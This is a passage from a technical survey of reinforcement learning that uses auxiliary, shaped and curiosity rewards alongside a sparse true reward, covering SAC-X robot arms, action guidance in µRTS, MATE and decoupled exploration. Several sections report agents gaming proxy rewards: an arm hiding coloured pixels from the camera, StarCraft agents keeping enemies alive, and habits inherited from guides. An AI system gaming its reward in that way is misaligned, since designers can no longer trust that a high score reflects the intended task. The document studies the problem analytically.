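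The simulated arm was a Kinova Jaco with nine joints, including three in the fingers. In each run, 36 copies of the arm collected data in parallel, and Riedmiller and colleagues reported the median of five runs. With the uniform scheduler, the agent stacked well after about 5,000 episodes per copy, or 180,000 episodes and about 900 hours of arm movement in total. With the learned scheduler, it needed fewer episodes and performed slightly better in the end. The agent first learned to touch the block or stay away from it, then to move it, and finally to stack it. It could also learn from two camera images instead of exact block positions, though more slowly.

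In a second experiment, a 12 cm long banana-shaped object replaced the small block, and the 13 proxies stayed the same. A conventional shaped reward would have needed careful retuning for the new shape. Both schedulers solved this task too, and the learned one had a clearer advantage than in the first experiment. Riedmiller and colleagues suggest that balancing a banana takes fine adjustment, and that the learned scheduler helps by giving the main intention more practice.

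They then trained the agent to stack the two blocks in either order. This took only 2,500 more episodes per copy than learning one order, because the agent learned both tasks from the same stored data. When an episode began with the blocks stacked in the wrong order, the policy first took the top block off and then stacked them in the required order, although no reward specified that sequence.

The hardest task added a box with a lid and had four main tasks (opening the box, putting in the first block, putting in the second, and having both inside) and 15 proxies. Only SAC-Q learned all four main tasks. SAC-U learned to put one block in the box but not both. When there are several main tasks, SAC-Q keeps a scheduler for each and picks one at random. The scheduler for the two-block task starts with a table of zeros, but the other three can already favour intentions that bring blocks to the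 box, which may be how the arm first got both blocks inside.

### Ten hours on a real arm

The real Jaco arm had to learn only from its own experience. Riedmiller and colleagues estimated that learning to control all nine joints would take several days of continuous running, so they let the agent control only the velocity of the hand and the opening of the fingers. The proxy rewards were for opening the fingers, closing them and bringing the hand close to the block. SAC-Q learned to lift the block in about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials.

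However, the true reward in this experiment rose in proportion to the block's height, up to a maximum at 7.5 cm above the table, so it was not purely sparse. The agent therefore had guidance from the true reward as well as from the proxies, which makes this result weaker evidence about proxy-driven exploration than the simulated stacking result.

In another test, the arm had to move the block to a given place. It learned to drag the block, push it with one finger, and carry it, and it corrected the block's position after putting it down inaccurately.

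### Training on every reward but acting on one

SAC-X could help in two ways. The auxiliary intentions collect data that the main intention would not, and training on many rewards may also improve how the network represents blocks and hands. To separate these effects, Riedmiller and colleagues ran a control on the stacking task that trained all 14 intentions with Retrace but used only the main intention to act. They call it IUA, after the Intentional Unintentional Agent, an earlier agent of similar design. They also ran DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm that trains one policy on the true reward only.

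| Agent | Trains on the proxies | Proxies guide the arm | Result on stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-X, either scheduler | Yes | Yes | Learned reliably in all five runs |
| No-scheduling control (IUA) | Yes | No | Occasional early successes, then late and unreliable learning |
| DDPG | No | No | Never learned |

The first two agents differ only in which policies collect the data, so the difference in their performance measures how much the proxy rewards help by guiding exploration, separately from their effect on the network. Most of the benefit in speed and reliability came from this guidance.

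It is more surprising that the control learned at all, because its arm only ever followed the main intention, which for a long time had almost no true reward to learn from. Riedmiller and colleagues presume that the layers shared by all the intentions biased the arm towards touching and lifting the block, and that Retrace quickly spread the rare rewards back along the trajectory. They did not test this explanation. Comparing the control with DDPG does not isolate the effect of the shared layers either, because DDPG also lacks Retrace and chooses its actions differently.

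If their explanation is right, proxy rewards can change the final policy's behaviour even if they never guide the arm. This helped in the stacking task because stacking requires touching and lifting. With poor proxies, the same mechanism could make the policy worse.

### Where proxy bias could remain

In SAC-X, the main intention's reward excludes the proxies, but the proxies still affect its network. All the intentions share the policy's first two layers, which have 200 units each, and each intention then has two smaller layers of its own. Training averages the gradients from all the intentions in the shared layers, so in the stacking task the true reward supplies one gradient in 14. Only the main intention's own two layers learn from the true reward alone. Controlled tests of shared layers came later, with game-playing agents.

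Other features of the design limit the bias. The scheduler can choose the main intention, so the final policy regularly acts on its own estimates, and the resulting data can correct its overestimates. SAC-Q schedules this policy more often as it improves. By the end of training, the schedule with the highest true return was to run the stacking intention twice in a row. SAC-Q also made little use of proxies that did not lead to stacking, such as the one for moving the larger block, and learned faster as a result.

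The scheduler cannot detect that the arm has missed a better way of stacking. Its table compares the true returns that followed each choice, so it has no entry for a method that no intention ever produced. If the proxies led the arm to a slow but successful method, the scheduler would give that method a good score.

Riedmiller and colleagues measured success at the main task, not how the proxies influenced the way the arm performed it, so how much bias remained is unknown. They had no policy that learned to stack without proxies to compare against, because DDPG, the only agent that trained without them, never learned the task. They could have trained the final policy with different sets of proxies and compared the results, or added deliberately misleading proxies, but they did neither. Their experiments show that good proxies can guide the arm to a policy that scores well on the true reward,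 but they don't show what bad proxies would do.

### Proxies from raw sensors

Partial evidence about bad proxies came two years later. The rewards for stacking had relied on knowing where each block was and on someone deciding that "above" and "close" mattered. Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, replaced them with rewards for changing what the robot's sensors report. For a sensor value $z$ with a known range, one kind of proxy rewards the agent for bringing $z$ close to a target $\hat z$, usually the minimum or the maximum:

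$$r = 1 - \frac{|z - \hat z|}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}} .$$

The other kind rewards an increase in $z$ and penalises a decrease, or the reverse. A touch sensor reading or a joint angle can serve as $z$ directly. For a camera image, a program picks out the pixels of a chosen colour and uses their mean horizontal or vertical position as $z$. If the chosen colour matches the block, the agent can earn these rewards by pushing the block around, since they are not defined in terms of gripping or lifting.

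With four such proxies, a simulated Sawyer arm learned to lift a block using camera images. Its true reward came only from holding the block at least 15 cm above the basket. Learning took about 4,000 episodes on each of 64 copies of the arm. Without the proxies, it never learned the task. An agent with a conventional shaped reward learned faster, but that reward required the block's exact position, which is harder to obtain on a real robot. Stacking took about 20,000 episodes per copy, or 1.28 million in all.

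A real arm learned to lift in about 9,000 episodes over six days, using two further proxies based on touch. Hertweck and colleagues then gave an arm a cup with a ball attached, and a true reward for catching the ball. Using four proxies for moving the coloured pixels, the arm learned to catch the ball reliably after about 4,000 episodes, or three days. The same simple proxies worked for both lifting and catching, which suggests that they do not build in much about either task.

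Not every proxy was useful. The block usually lay at the bottom of the basket, so the intention for moving its pixels downwards was of little use, but the agent still learned to lift. Other proxies did harm. When Hertweck and colleagues made more and more of the background the same colour as the block, the agent eventually stopped learning to interact with the block. Instead, it moved its arm in front of the camera, which hid some of the coloured pixels and so shifted their mean position. When they removed the penalty for moving the pixels in the wrong direction, the agent also exploited the camera view. It waved its gripper back and forth, hiding and revealing the block, and collected a reward each time the mean position moved in the right direction.

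These agents had learned to earn the proxy reward without making progress on the task. A learned scheduler might not have helped, because if the arm never lifts the block, the table of true returns stays at zero and the scheduler has no basis for favoring one intention over another. The bias here is one of omission, and it is easy to notice because the final policy fails outright. Hertweck and colleagues do not report a case in which a flawed proxy produced a policy that worked but was worse than it could have been.

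### The same rewards, summed and separated

*What, not how* (Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues, 2020) compared two uses of the same proxy rewards on a real robot learning to insert a peg into a hole. The peg had a star-shaped tip that fits the hole only if it is the right way round. If it is the wrong way round, the peg has to be turned about its long axis, but the robot's controls do not allow that rotation while the robot is holding the peg. The six proxy rewards were for reaching the peg, opening the fingers, grasping, lifting, moving the peg to the hole and lining it up with the direction of insertion. The true reward was for completing the insertion. None of the rewards was specifically for rotating the peg.

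The first agent maximised the average of all seven rewards with a single policy. It learned to reach the peg and push it close to the hole, but got no further. In 10 days on the real robot it did not insert the peg once. This failure differs from the one at the junction, where the summed objective had the wrong optimum. Here, inserting the peg would have added to the score without reducing any of the other rewards needed to get there, so a perfect optimiser would have inserted it. The agent failed because the sum gave it too little incentive to explore beyond what it could already do.

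The second agent used SAC-X, with the six skill rewards as auxiliary tasks and insertion as the main task. It made its first insertion after about 5,000 episodes, or nearly five days. After 21,000 episodes and nearly 21 days, it succeeded in 85% of trials when the peg started the right way round and in 73% when it did not. The comparison is limited because Vezzani and colleagues trained each agent only once on the real robot, and because the second agent also had a different kind of policy, built from movement components that all the tasks shared. But the summed reward also failed in simulation, where they made three runs.

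The agent found two unplanned ways of turning the peg. It dropped the peg, preferably on the sloping sides of the basket, until it landed the right way round, and it poked the star-shaped tip until the peg flipped over. It gradually gave up poking, which was slower and often pressed hard enough to trigger a safety stop. Dropping the peg gives up the rewards for grasping and lifting, although it earns the one for opening the fingers. The final policy could therefore act against some of the proxies when doing so helped earn the true reward, even though it used components trained on all of them. This is some of the best evidence in the SAC-X work that proxies used for exploration need not determine the solution.

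Vezzani and colleagues then restarted training with untrained networks, keeping the old data while the robot collected new episodes. The new agent first inserted the peg after about 500 episodes, or half a day, and reached a 90% success rate whichever way round the peg started. The old data evidently could support a better policy than the first agent had learned from them. But this was a single run, and the new agent also learned from new data, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from starting afresh.

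### More fingers and fewer rewards

The proxies in the insertion study suited a gripper with two fingers. *DemoStart* (2024), a study of robot hands with several fingers, shows how much such proxies depend on the robot. It compared SAC-X with its own method, which learns from demonstrations. The auxiliary rewards for SAC-X still had to be designed by trial and error, even though they were not part of the final objective. A simple reward for reaching the object, which had been essential for the older arms, caused new problems because the hand could move in so many more ways. Sparse proxies were not enough, so the final set included denser rewards and terms to regularise the hand's movements.

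In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) used examples instead of reward functions. For each task they supplied examples of finished states, such as a block in its slot, and the agent learned to reach similar states. The auxiliary tasks were to reach, grasp, lift and release. As in SAC-X, a scheduler switched between policies that all learned from the same buffer, and only the main policy was used after training.

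At first this made some results worse. On the harder tasks with a simulated Panda arm, success rates rose and then fell as training continued. Ablett and colleagues traced the problem to overestimated values. A state on the way to success cannot be worth more than success itself, so the agent's estimates during an episode should not exceed its estimates for the examples of success. They found that the estimates did exceed this limit in unfamiliar states, such as when the arm gripped both blocks at once or had nearly inserted the wrong block. The policy then steered the arm toward those states instead of the goal.

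This is extrapolation error, and Ablett and colleagues suspect that data from several policies made it worse. None of the auxiliary tasks was to insert a block, so pursuing a proxy does not fully explain why an agent tries to insert the wrong one.

Their remedy is a penalty on any estimate that leaves the possible range:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \max\big(Q(s,a) - Q_{\max},\, 0\big)^2 + \max\big(Q_{\min} - Q(s,a),\, 0\big)^2 \Big],$$

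where $Q_{\max}$ is the average value of the success examples, $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest return possible and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It stopped the decline, and values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 worked equally well. On simpler tasks it made no difference. An existing form of pessimistic training did not solve the problem. Ablett and colleagues suggest that this is because it puts no limit on how large the values can grow overall.

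With the penalty, a real Panda arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. The same learner without auxiliary tasks or the penalty learned to do neither. The study also tested SAC-X in its original form, with true sparse rewards instead of examples. It had a version of the penalty but solved neither of the two hardest simulated tasks, unstacking and restacking blocks and inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare. The examples of success evidently helped the learner in a way that good exploration alone did not.

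The two groups also disagree about scheduling. Riedmiller and colleagues found that a learned scheduler was faster and was necessary for the box task. Ablett and colleagues used weighted random choices together with a few handwritten sequences, such as reach, grasp and lift, because this had worked better than a learned scheduler in their earlier work. Handwritten sequences can help before the first success, when a table of true returns is still empty, but they also put more of the designer's idea of the solution into the data.

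### Guides and schedules in 2026

Robot learning in 2026 has other sources of guidance. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model reads a task description and writes a control program that takes the robot to states random exploration would rarely reach. Such a program guides exploration as the auxiliary intentions do, but it sometimes also shapes the final policy. In RLingua, the policy also learns by imitating the program, and in ExploRLLM, the policy learns corrections to a base controller. A flaw in the program could then affect the robot's behaviour directly, as well as through the data.

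Researchers are also still studying how to schedule a robot's practice. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a comparison of four schedulers on one real arm, using the same policies and session length. Two follow fixed rules. The other two learn to choose between attempting the task, moving the cube to a new starting position and asking a person for help. One of these learns from success alone, while the other subtracts a penalty for the resources each choice uses. The penalty puts a second term back into the scheduler's objective, but not into the objective of the policies it schedules. The first results cover only the two fixed-rule schedulers.

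## Agents trained on shaped rewards as guides in games

In strategy games, the proxy is often a shaped reward, which gives an agent points for steps that usually lead to victory, such as gathering resources or damaging the enemy. An agent can learn to collect these points without winning. Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II. On one map, the agents discovered that they earned more reward by keeping their opponents alive than by killing them. Their median win rate was zero, compared with 100% for two rival methods.

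In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) used an agent trained on shaped rewards to guide another agent, then gradually withdrew the guidance. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor had earlier used the same name in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the guide was a planning algorithm of modest skill. Huang and Ontañón's guide instead learns from the shaped reward throughout training.

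### A guide that acts less and less

Action guidance works as follows:

1. The designer sets up a main agent, which learns only from the sparse true reward, and one or more auxiliary agents, which learn from shaped rewards. The experiments used one auxiliary agent.
2. At each time step, the auxiliary agent chooses the action with probability $\varepsilon$, which starts at 95%. Otherwise the main agent chooses.
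3. Both agents train on the resulting data, each with its own reward.
4. After a fixed number of steps, $\varepsilon$ begins to fall in a straight line, usually to zero.
5. The main agent then acts alone and continues to learn.

Unlike the learned scheduler in SAC-X, this schedule does not depend on how useful the guide has been. Huang and Ontañón tried a short and a long version. The short one held $\varepsilon$ at 95% for 800,000 steps and lowered it to zero over the next million, while the long one held it at 95% for 2 million steps and lowered it to zero over the next 7 million. In a run of 10 million steps, the guide chooses about 12% of all actions under the short schedule and 52% under the long one.

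### Learning from the guide's actions

The main agent learns by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference from what the agent expected is the advantage, $A_t$. Since the guide chose most of the early actions, an unbiased gradient would have to weight each episode by a product of probability ratios, with the high variance that this brings. Huang and Ontañón instead used the objective from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm:

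$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the main agent's policy and $b$ is whichever policy chose the action. The clip function keeps the ratio within a small distance $\kappa$ of 1. Suppose the guide takes an action 90% of the time and the main agent would take it 9% of the time. The ratio is then 0.1. If the action turned out well, the main agent becomes more likely to take it, but the update is only a tenth of its usual size. If the action turned out badly, there is no update, because the main agent already takes it much less often than the guide does. The main agent therefore learns slowly from a guide that behaves very differently.

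This correction covers only the action at step $t$. The advantage also depends on what happened afterwards, and early in training the guide chose nearly all of the later actions too. An action can therefore look good because the guide followed it up well, even if the main agent could not yet do so. The guide's actions also affect which states appear in the data. Both distortions shrink as $\varepsilon$ falls.

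In early experiments, the main agent sometimes settled on a useless policy. Huang and Ontañón attributed this to too many updates from data without any reward. They added an option that skips an agent's update when a stretch of play contains no reward for that agent. In a game scored by its result, this also skips draws, so the agent gets less evidence about plans that often lead to draws.

### Scores in a small strategy game

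The test environment was µRTS, a simple strategy game in which players harvest resources, construct buildings, produce units and fight, here on a 10-by-10 map. Huang and Ontañón set three tasks:

- In LearnToAttack, the true reward was 1 for each valid attack on a stationary enemy at the other side of the map. The shaped reward also paid for getting closer to the enemy base.
- In ProduceCombatUnits, the true reward was 1 for each combat unit. The shaped reward was 7 for each combat unit and 1 each for harvesting resources and constructing buildings.
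- In DefeatRandomEnemy, the true reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward was 5 for winning and 7 for each combat unit, with smaller amounts for harvesting, attacking, producing workers, constructing buildings and approaching the enemy base.

The table gives the average true reward per episode over ten runs.

| Training | LearnToAttack | ProduceCombatUnits | DefeatRandomEnemy |
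|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Shaped reward only | 9.99 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short guidance, skipping unrewarded data | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.06 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long guidance, skipping unrewarded data | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.57 |

Agents trained only on the sparse reward learned nothing useful in the two harder tasks. Action guidance had a large advantage over the shaped reward only in DefeatRandomEnemy, and only with the long schedule and the skipping option. The short schedule did no better than no guidance in that task, but with skipping it was the best guided method in ProduceCombatUnits. A designer can't predict from these results which version a new task will need.

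Huang and Ontañón also tested a mixture that left the guide choosing half of the actions instead of withdrawing it fully. It scored 0.29 in DefeatRandomEnemy and did nearly as well as the best methods in the other two tasks. However, the two agents earned those scores acting together, so the scores don't show what the main agent had learned by itself.

### Habits that the score does not measure

In DefeatRandomEnemy, a typical agent trained on the shaped reward produced workers and combat units, constructed buildings and attacked the enemy, but still had not won after 6,000 time steps. A typical agent trained with action guidance was about to win after 440. The shaped reward encourages this delay because it gives more for producing another combat unit than for winning, and the agent can't collect any more reward once it wins. With the long schedule, the main agent almost always learned to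 rush the enemy with workers, which is an efficient way to beat an opponent that moves at random.

The difference in ProduceCombatUnits was less obvious. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested all the resources before they produced any combat units, and a typical one had three units after 1,410 time steps. Agents with short guidance learned to harvest and produce at the same time, and a typical one had three units after 890. Professional players do the same because it prepares them for an early attack. The scores of 9.57 and 9.48 do not reflect this difference because they count the units regardless of when the agent produced them.

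Agents with long guidance also harvested everything first. They had never trained on the shaped reward themselves, but they picked up the habit from a guide trained on it. Huang and Ontañón conclude that more guidance helps the main agent find the sparse reward consistently but also biases how it does the task. Their habit is direct evidence of leftover bias, which a comparison of scores alone would have missed. The cause is less certain, because the long schedule gave the main agent more guidance but also left it only a million steps alone at the end of a 10-million-step run, compared with 8.2 million under the short schedule. With more time alone, it might have dropped the habit.

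### Letting a controller choose the guide

A fixed schedule requires the designer to guess when the guide will stop being useful. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) leave that decision to a learned controller. Their method, the Multi-Agent Task Ensemble (MATE), is for teams of agents that share one sparse true reward and have one or more proxies, which they call assistance rewards. Each member of the team has three kinds of policy:

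- a true-reward policy, which learns from the true reward alone;
- an assisting policy for each assistance reward;
- a controller, which learns from the true reward and chooses at each time step which of the other policies will act.

All of these policies learn from the same experience, whichever one collected it. The controller can learn to stop choosing an assisting policy that lowers the team's true return, and the true-reward policy can learn from any wins that an assisting policy leads to.

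In action guidance, only the main agent acts once guidance ends. In MATE, the finished system keeps the controller and all the policies it chooses among, so a policy trained on a proxy may still choose some of the actions. This does no harm if the controller selects such a policy only when it helps, but if the controller overestimates how much an assisting policy helps, the team pursues the proxy directly.

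### What the convergence result covers

Yang and colleagues state that MATE converges to the optimal policy with tabular Q-learning, but their three-page paper gives neither a proof nor a list of assumptions. For the true-reward policy, convergence follows from Watkins and Dayan's theorem if the theorem's conditions hold. One condition is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. The controller could violate this by settling on a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, so the system has to keep choosing some actions at random. Once the true-reward policy is optimal, the controller cannot do better than to choose it in every state.

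The theorem also assumes a single agent that observes the full state of an environment with fixed rules. A team counts as a single agent if one table covers every combination of its members' actions. If each member keeps its own table, the environment changes from that member's point of view whenever a teammate learns, and the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if the agents see only part of the battlefield, as in StarCraft.

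Yang and colleagues also built a version of MATE on PPO, using a correction from Zawalski and colleagues called MA-Trace. It limits each ratio between the learning policy $\pi$ and the acting policy $\mu$ to a maximum $\bar\rho$, usually 1. Zawalski and colleagues prove that the estimated values then converge to those of a third policy,

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a \mid s),\; \pi(a \mid s)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a' \mid s),\; \pi(a' \mid s)\big)},$$

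which lies between the other two. Suppose an assisting policy attacks 90% of the time and retreats 10% of the time, while the true-reward policy attacks 20% of the time and retreats 80%. With a cap of 1, the formula gives weights of 0.2 to attacking and 0.1 to retreating. The estimated values are therefore those of a policy that attacks two thirds of the time, and more data from the same two policies would not change that. A cap of 8 would remove the bias in this example, but it would increase the variance.

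Retrace, the correction used in SAC-X, also caps its ratios, but it does not have this bias in the tabular case because it estimates the value of an action already taken. MA-Trace estimates the value of a state, so it must also correct for the choice of the first action, and the cap omits part of that correction. Zawalski and colleagues designed MA-Trace for data from slightly outdated copies of the policy being trained. An assisting policy with a different reward can differ from the learning policy much more than those copies do.

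### Assistance rewards that mislead

Yang and colleagues tested MATE with a biased proxy in a StarCraft battle where the team controls three marines. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The assistance reward counted only the damage the team dealt, so it gave the marines no reason to protect themselves. Teams trained on the assistance reward alone, or on its weighted or unweighted sum with the true reward, won about half their battles. The true reward alone was too sparse to teach a good policy. MATE won close to 100% of the time, both with PPO and with a value-based method.

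The proxy in this test was flawed but very useful. A team that maximises damage wins about half its battles, so the data soon contain plenty of wins, and the true-reward policy only has to learn what separates wins from losses. The test does not show what happens when the proxy leads the team away from winning altogether. The benchmark is also easy. Ellis, Cook and colleagues found that algorithms had reached near-perfect performance on the standard StarCraft tasks, which have too little randomness and hidden information to require agents to respond in complex ways to what they observe.

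One competing method, from *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), matched MATE's win rate. It trains two policies for each team member, one on a proxy reward and one on the team's true reward. The proxy policy collects all the data. Clipping would remove most of the true-reward policy's updates while the two policies differ widely, so at first a penalty on the difference pulls the true-reward policy towards the proxy policy. This penalty fades during training while another grows, so the proxy policy gradually comes to behave like the true-reward policy. Until the first penalty fades, however, the proxy reward affects the true-reward policy's training objective as well as its data.

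Wang and colleagues tested this method with more harmful proxies than the one in the StarCraft battle. In one task, four agents had to find two landmarks, and a landmark counted as found only when at least two agents were at it. The proxy penalised each agent for its distance from the nearest landmark not yet found. When the team found one, the penalty jumped because the next landmark was further away, so agents that followed the proxy learned to stay where they were. Other methods found one landmark at most. The two-policy method earned a higher true reward than they did, and its proxy reward fell late in training as its agents stopped staying in place.

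In another task, three agents had to meet at a landmark much smaller than themselves. Collisions were unavoidable, but the proxy penalised them. Agents trained on the proxy alone succeeded less often as they became better at avoiding each other. The two-policy method earned far more true reward than any alternative, and less proxy reward than the proxy-only agents. These tests are stronger evidence than the StarCraft battle that a final policy can learn to act against its guide. But even here the proxies first brought the agents close to the landmarks, where they could find the true reward.

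### After the guide has gone

A guide can become less useful as it learns. Wang and colleagues trained teams for simulated football, where the true reward was 1 for a goal and the proxies rewarded behaviour such as good passes, shots and keeping the ball. A team trained on the proxies alone scored more and more goals for about 15 million steps, then fewer as it found better ways of earning the proxy rewards. In a simpler task, they removed the penalties that kept the proxy policy and the final policy close to each other. The proxy policy gradually went back to pursuing its own reward, and the final policy could learn less and less from it.

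Withdrawing the guide prevents this. Once the main agent acts alone, it learns from the states it visits itself and no longer needs to correct for another policy's choices. Its advantage estimates measure how well an action works when the main agent also chooses the actions that follow. When it overestimates an action, it tries that action and corrects the estimate from the result.

But the main agent starts from what it learned under guidance, and action guidance gives it no new incentive to visit places the guide avoided. Suppose it still departs from the guide's habits only once in 20 steps, and a better plan requires four such departures in a row. If the departures are independent, it makes all four in about one attempt in 160,000. If the first three earn nothing or lose reward, it may become even less likely to try them. A region the guide never reached can therefore stay unvisited long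 after guidance ends. Neither a falling $\varepsilon$ nor a controller that chooses among existing policies is designed to look for such omissions.

The football experiment allows a rare check on whether the proxies held the agents back, because a team trained only on goals eventually learned to play well. Wang and colleagues' two-policy team averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. The goals-only team had caught up by the end of the 50 million steps, so the final scores give no sign that the proxies had held the two-policy team back. However, the two-policy team made more tackles and shots than any other team throughout training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of greater skill, but the proxies had rewarded winning the ball and shooting from good positions, so it could also be a habit left over from the guide.

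## Curiosity rewards with a separate policy for the task

The guides in µRTS and football passed on habits that came from a designer's idea of good play. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, so the reward doesn't build in such an idea. But it can still draw the agent away from the task, and it keeps changing as the agent learns.

### Counting and predicting

The count-based reward of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ works well in a small grid. But when the states are camera images or joint angles, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count would be 1. Some methods therefore group similar states and count visits to each group. Others use pseudo-counts, which go up by 1 for the current state and by smaller amounts for states near it.

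Prediction-based rewards instead measure the agent's errors, because an agent usually predicts familiar things better than new ones. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts a compressed description $\phi$ of the next state and rewards the agent with the squared error:

$$r^{\text{proxy}} = \big\lVert \hat\phi(s') - \phi(s') \big\rVert^2 .$$

It learns $\phi$ by predicting each action the agent took from the states before and after it, so $\phi$ mostly captures things the agent can affect. Random network distillation (RND) is simpler. One network has fixed random weights, and another learns to reproduce its output in the states the agent visits. The second network's error is large in states unlike those the agent has seen.

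Prediction errors do not always fade. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image may never leave a television showing random static, because the static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

### Learning from a curious policy's data

In Schäfer and colleagues' Decoupled Reinforcement Learning (DeRL), the exploration policy takes every action during training. It learns from the summed rewards with A2C, an actor-critic method, while the final policy can learn with either an actor-critic method or Q-learning.

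The actor-critic version, DeA2C, adjusts the final policy $\pi$ to minimise the average of

$$-\rho\, A \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}, \qquad A = r^{\text{true}} + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $b$ is the exploration policy and $V$ is the estimated value of a state under the final policy. It uses each batch of data for one update and then discards it. A variant called DePPO uses PPO instead.

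The Q-learning version, DeDQN, keeps 100,000 transitions in a replay buffer and uses no probability ratios. Q-learning doesn't need them with one-step targets, but DeDQN's targets sum the true rewards from five steps and then add a value estimate. The exploration policy chose the last four of those five actions, so DeDQN's values partly reflect that policy's behavior. This gives the proxy another way to influence the final policy.

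### A task that requires stopping

In DeepSea the goal is in the far corner of the grid, so a novelty reward leads towards it. Schäfer and colleagues designed a second environment, Hallway, in which curiosity and the task conflict. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor with a goal to the right, and there may be empty cells beyond the goal. It can move left, move right or stay. It receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and another 1 each time it has stayed there for ten steps. It loses 0.01 for every step spent moving right or staying, and an episode lasts twice as many steps as the agent needs to reach the goal.

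With the goal ten cells away, the best policy is to walk to it and stay there, for a return of $2 - 20 \times 0.01 = 1.80$. A policy that reaches the goal and then alternates between it and the cell on its left gets 0.85. The agent has to stay ten times in a row to discover that staying gives a higher return, and if it picks randomly among the three actions, it does so about once in 59,000 attempts. Curiosity makes this even less likely, because every step at the goal adds to its visit count and lowers the novelty reward there, while the novelty reward is higher in the empty cells beyond the goal.

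Schäfer and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 episodes with five random seeds and tested it every 1,000 episodes. The table shows average returns over all 100 tests for agents that used count-based rewards with $\lambda = 1$, so they reflect both how early and how well an agent learned. In "Hallway 20-20", the goal is 20 cells from the start, with 20 more cells beyond it. The summed agent has one policy, trained with A2C on the sum of both rewards.

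| Agent | DeepSea 14 | DeepSea 20 | DeepSea 24 | Hallway 10-10 | Hallway 20-20 | Hallway 30-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| DeA2C | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| DePPO | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| DeDQN | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The results are mixed. In DeepSea 24 and two of the harder Hallway tasks, DeA2C and DePPO reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents. In DeepSea 14, however, DeA2C averaged 0.65 against 0.94 for the summed agent. Both solved the task at their best, so they differed in how soon and how steadily they did so. DeDQN did best overall in DeepSea, but its returns were negative in 11 of its 12 Hallway results, which cover six tasks and two kinds of curiosity reward.

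The summed agent succeeded in DeepSea 14 partly because its bias had time to fade. It took 1.4 million steps in a grid with 105 reachable squares, or about 13,000 visits per square. By the end of the run, the novelty reward for an average square was below 0.01, compared with 1 for the goal, so there was little bias left for a separate policy to remove.

Few agents learned to stay at the goal. In Hallway 30-30, staying earns 3.40 and moving back and forth earns 0.55. DeA2C with ICM rewards averaged 1.69 in its best test, as it would if two runs stayed and three moved back and forth. The exploration policy trains partly on the true reward, so it may itself have learned to stay in the successful runs.

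### Too much curiosity and too little

The clearest advantage of a second policy appeared when Schäfer and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100. These are again average returns with count-based rewards:

| $\lambda$ | DeepSea 10: summed | DeepSea 10: DeA2C | DeepSea 10: DeDQN | Hallway 10-10: summed | Hallway 10-10: DeA2C | Hallway 10-10: DeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
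| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 | −0.09 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

When $\lambda$ was too large, the summed agent kept seeking novelty, while DeA2C could still learn the task from a very curious explorer. When $\lambda$ was too small, DeA2C did worse than the summed agent in Hallway. How quickly novelty faded had a similar effect. When each visit added only 0.01 to the count, and novelty lasted longer, the summed agent averaged −0.06 in Hallway and DeA2C averaged 0.84. When each visit added 100, the summed agent averaged 0.67 and DeA2C averaged 0.17. The pattern was less clear with ICM rewards, and DeA2C did worse than the summed agent in Hallway at $\lambda = 10$.

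At $\lambda = 10$, DeDQN's best test in Hallway averaged 1.60, the highest of any agent in that comparison and close to the maximum of 1.80, but its average over the whole run was 0.04. It had learned to stay at the goal and then lost the ability, so a lack of good data does not fully explain its failure. Schäfer and colleagues attribute the instability of their final policies to differences in how the two policies behave. In DeepSea 14, DeA2C's returns often dropped when its probability ratios became extreme, and capping the ratios with Retrace gave similar results.

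### Keeping the two policies close

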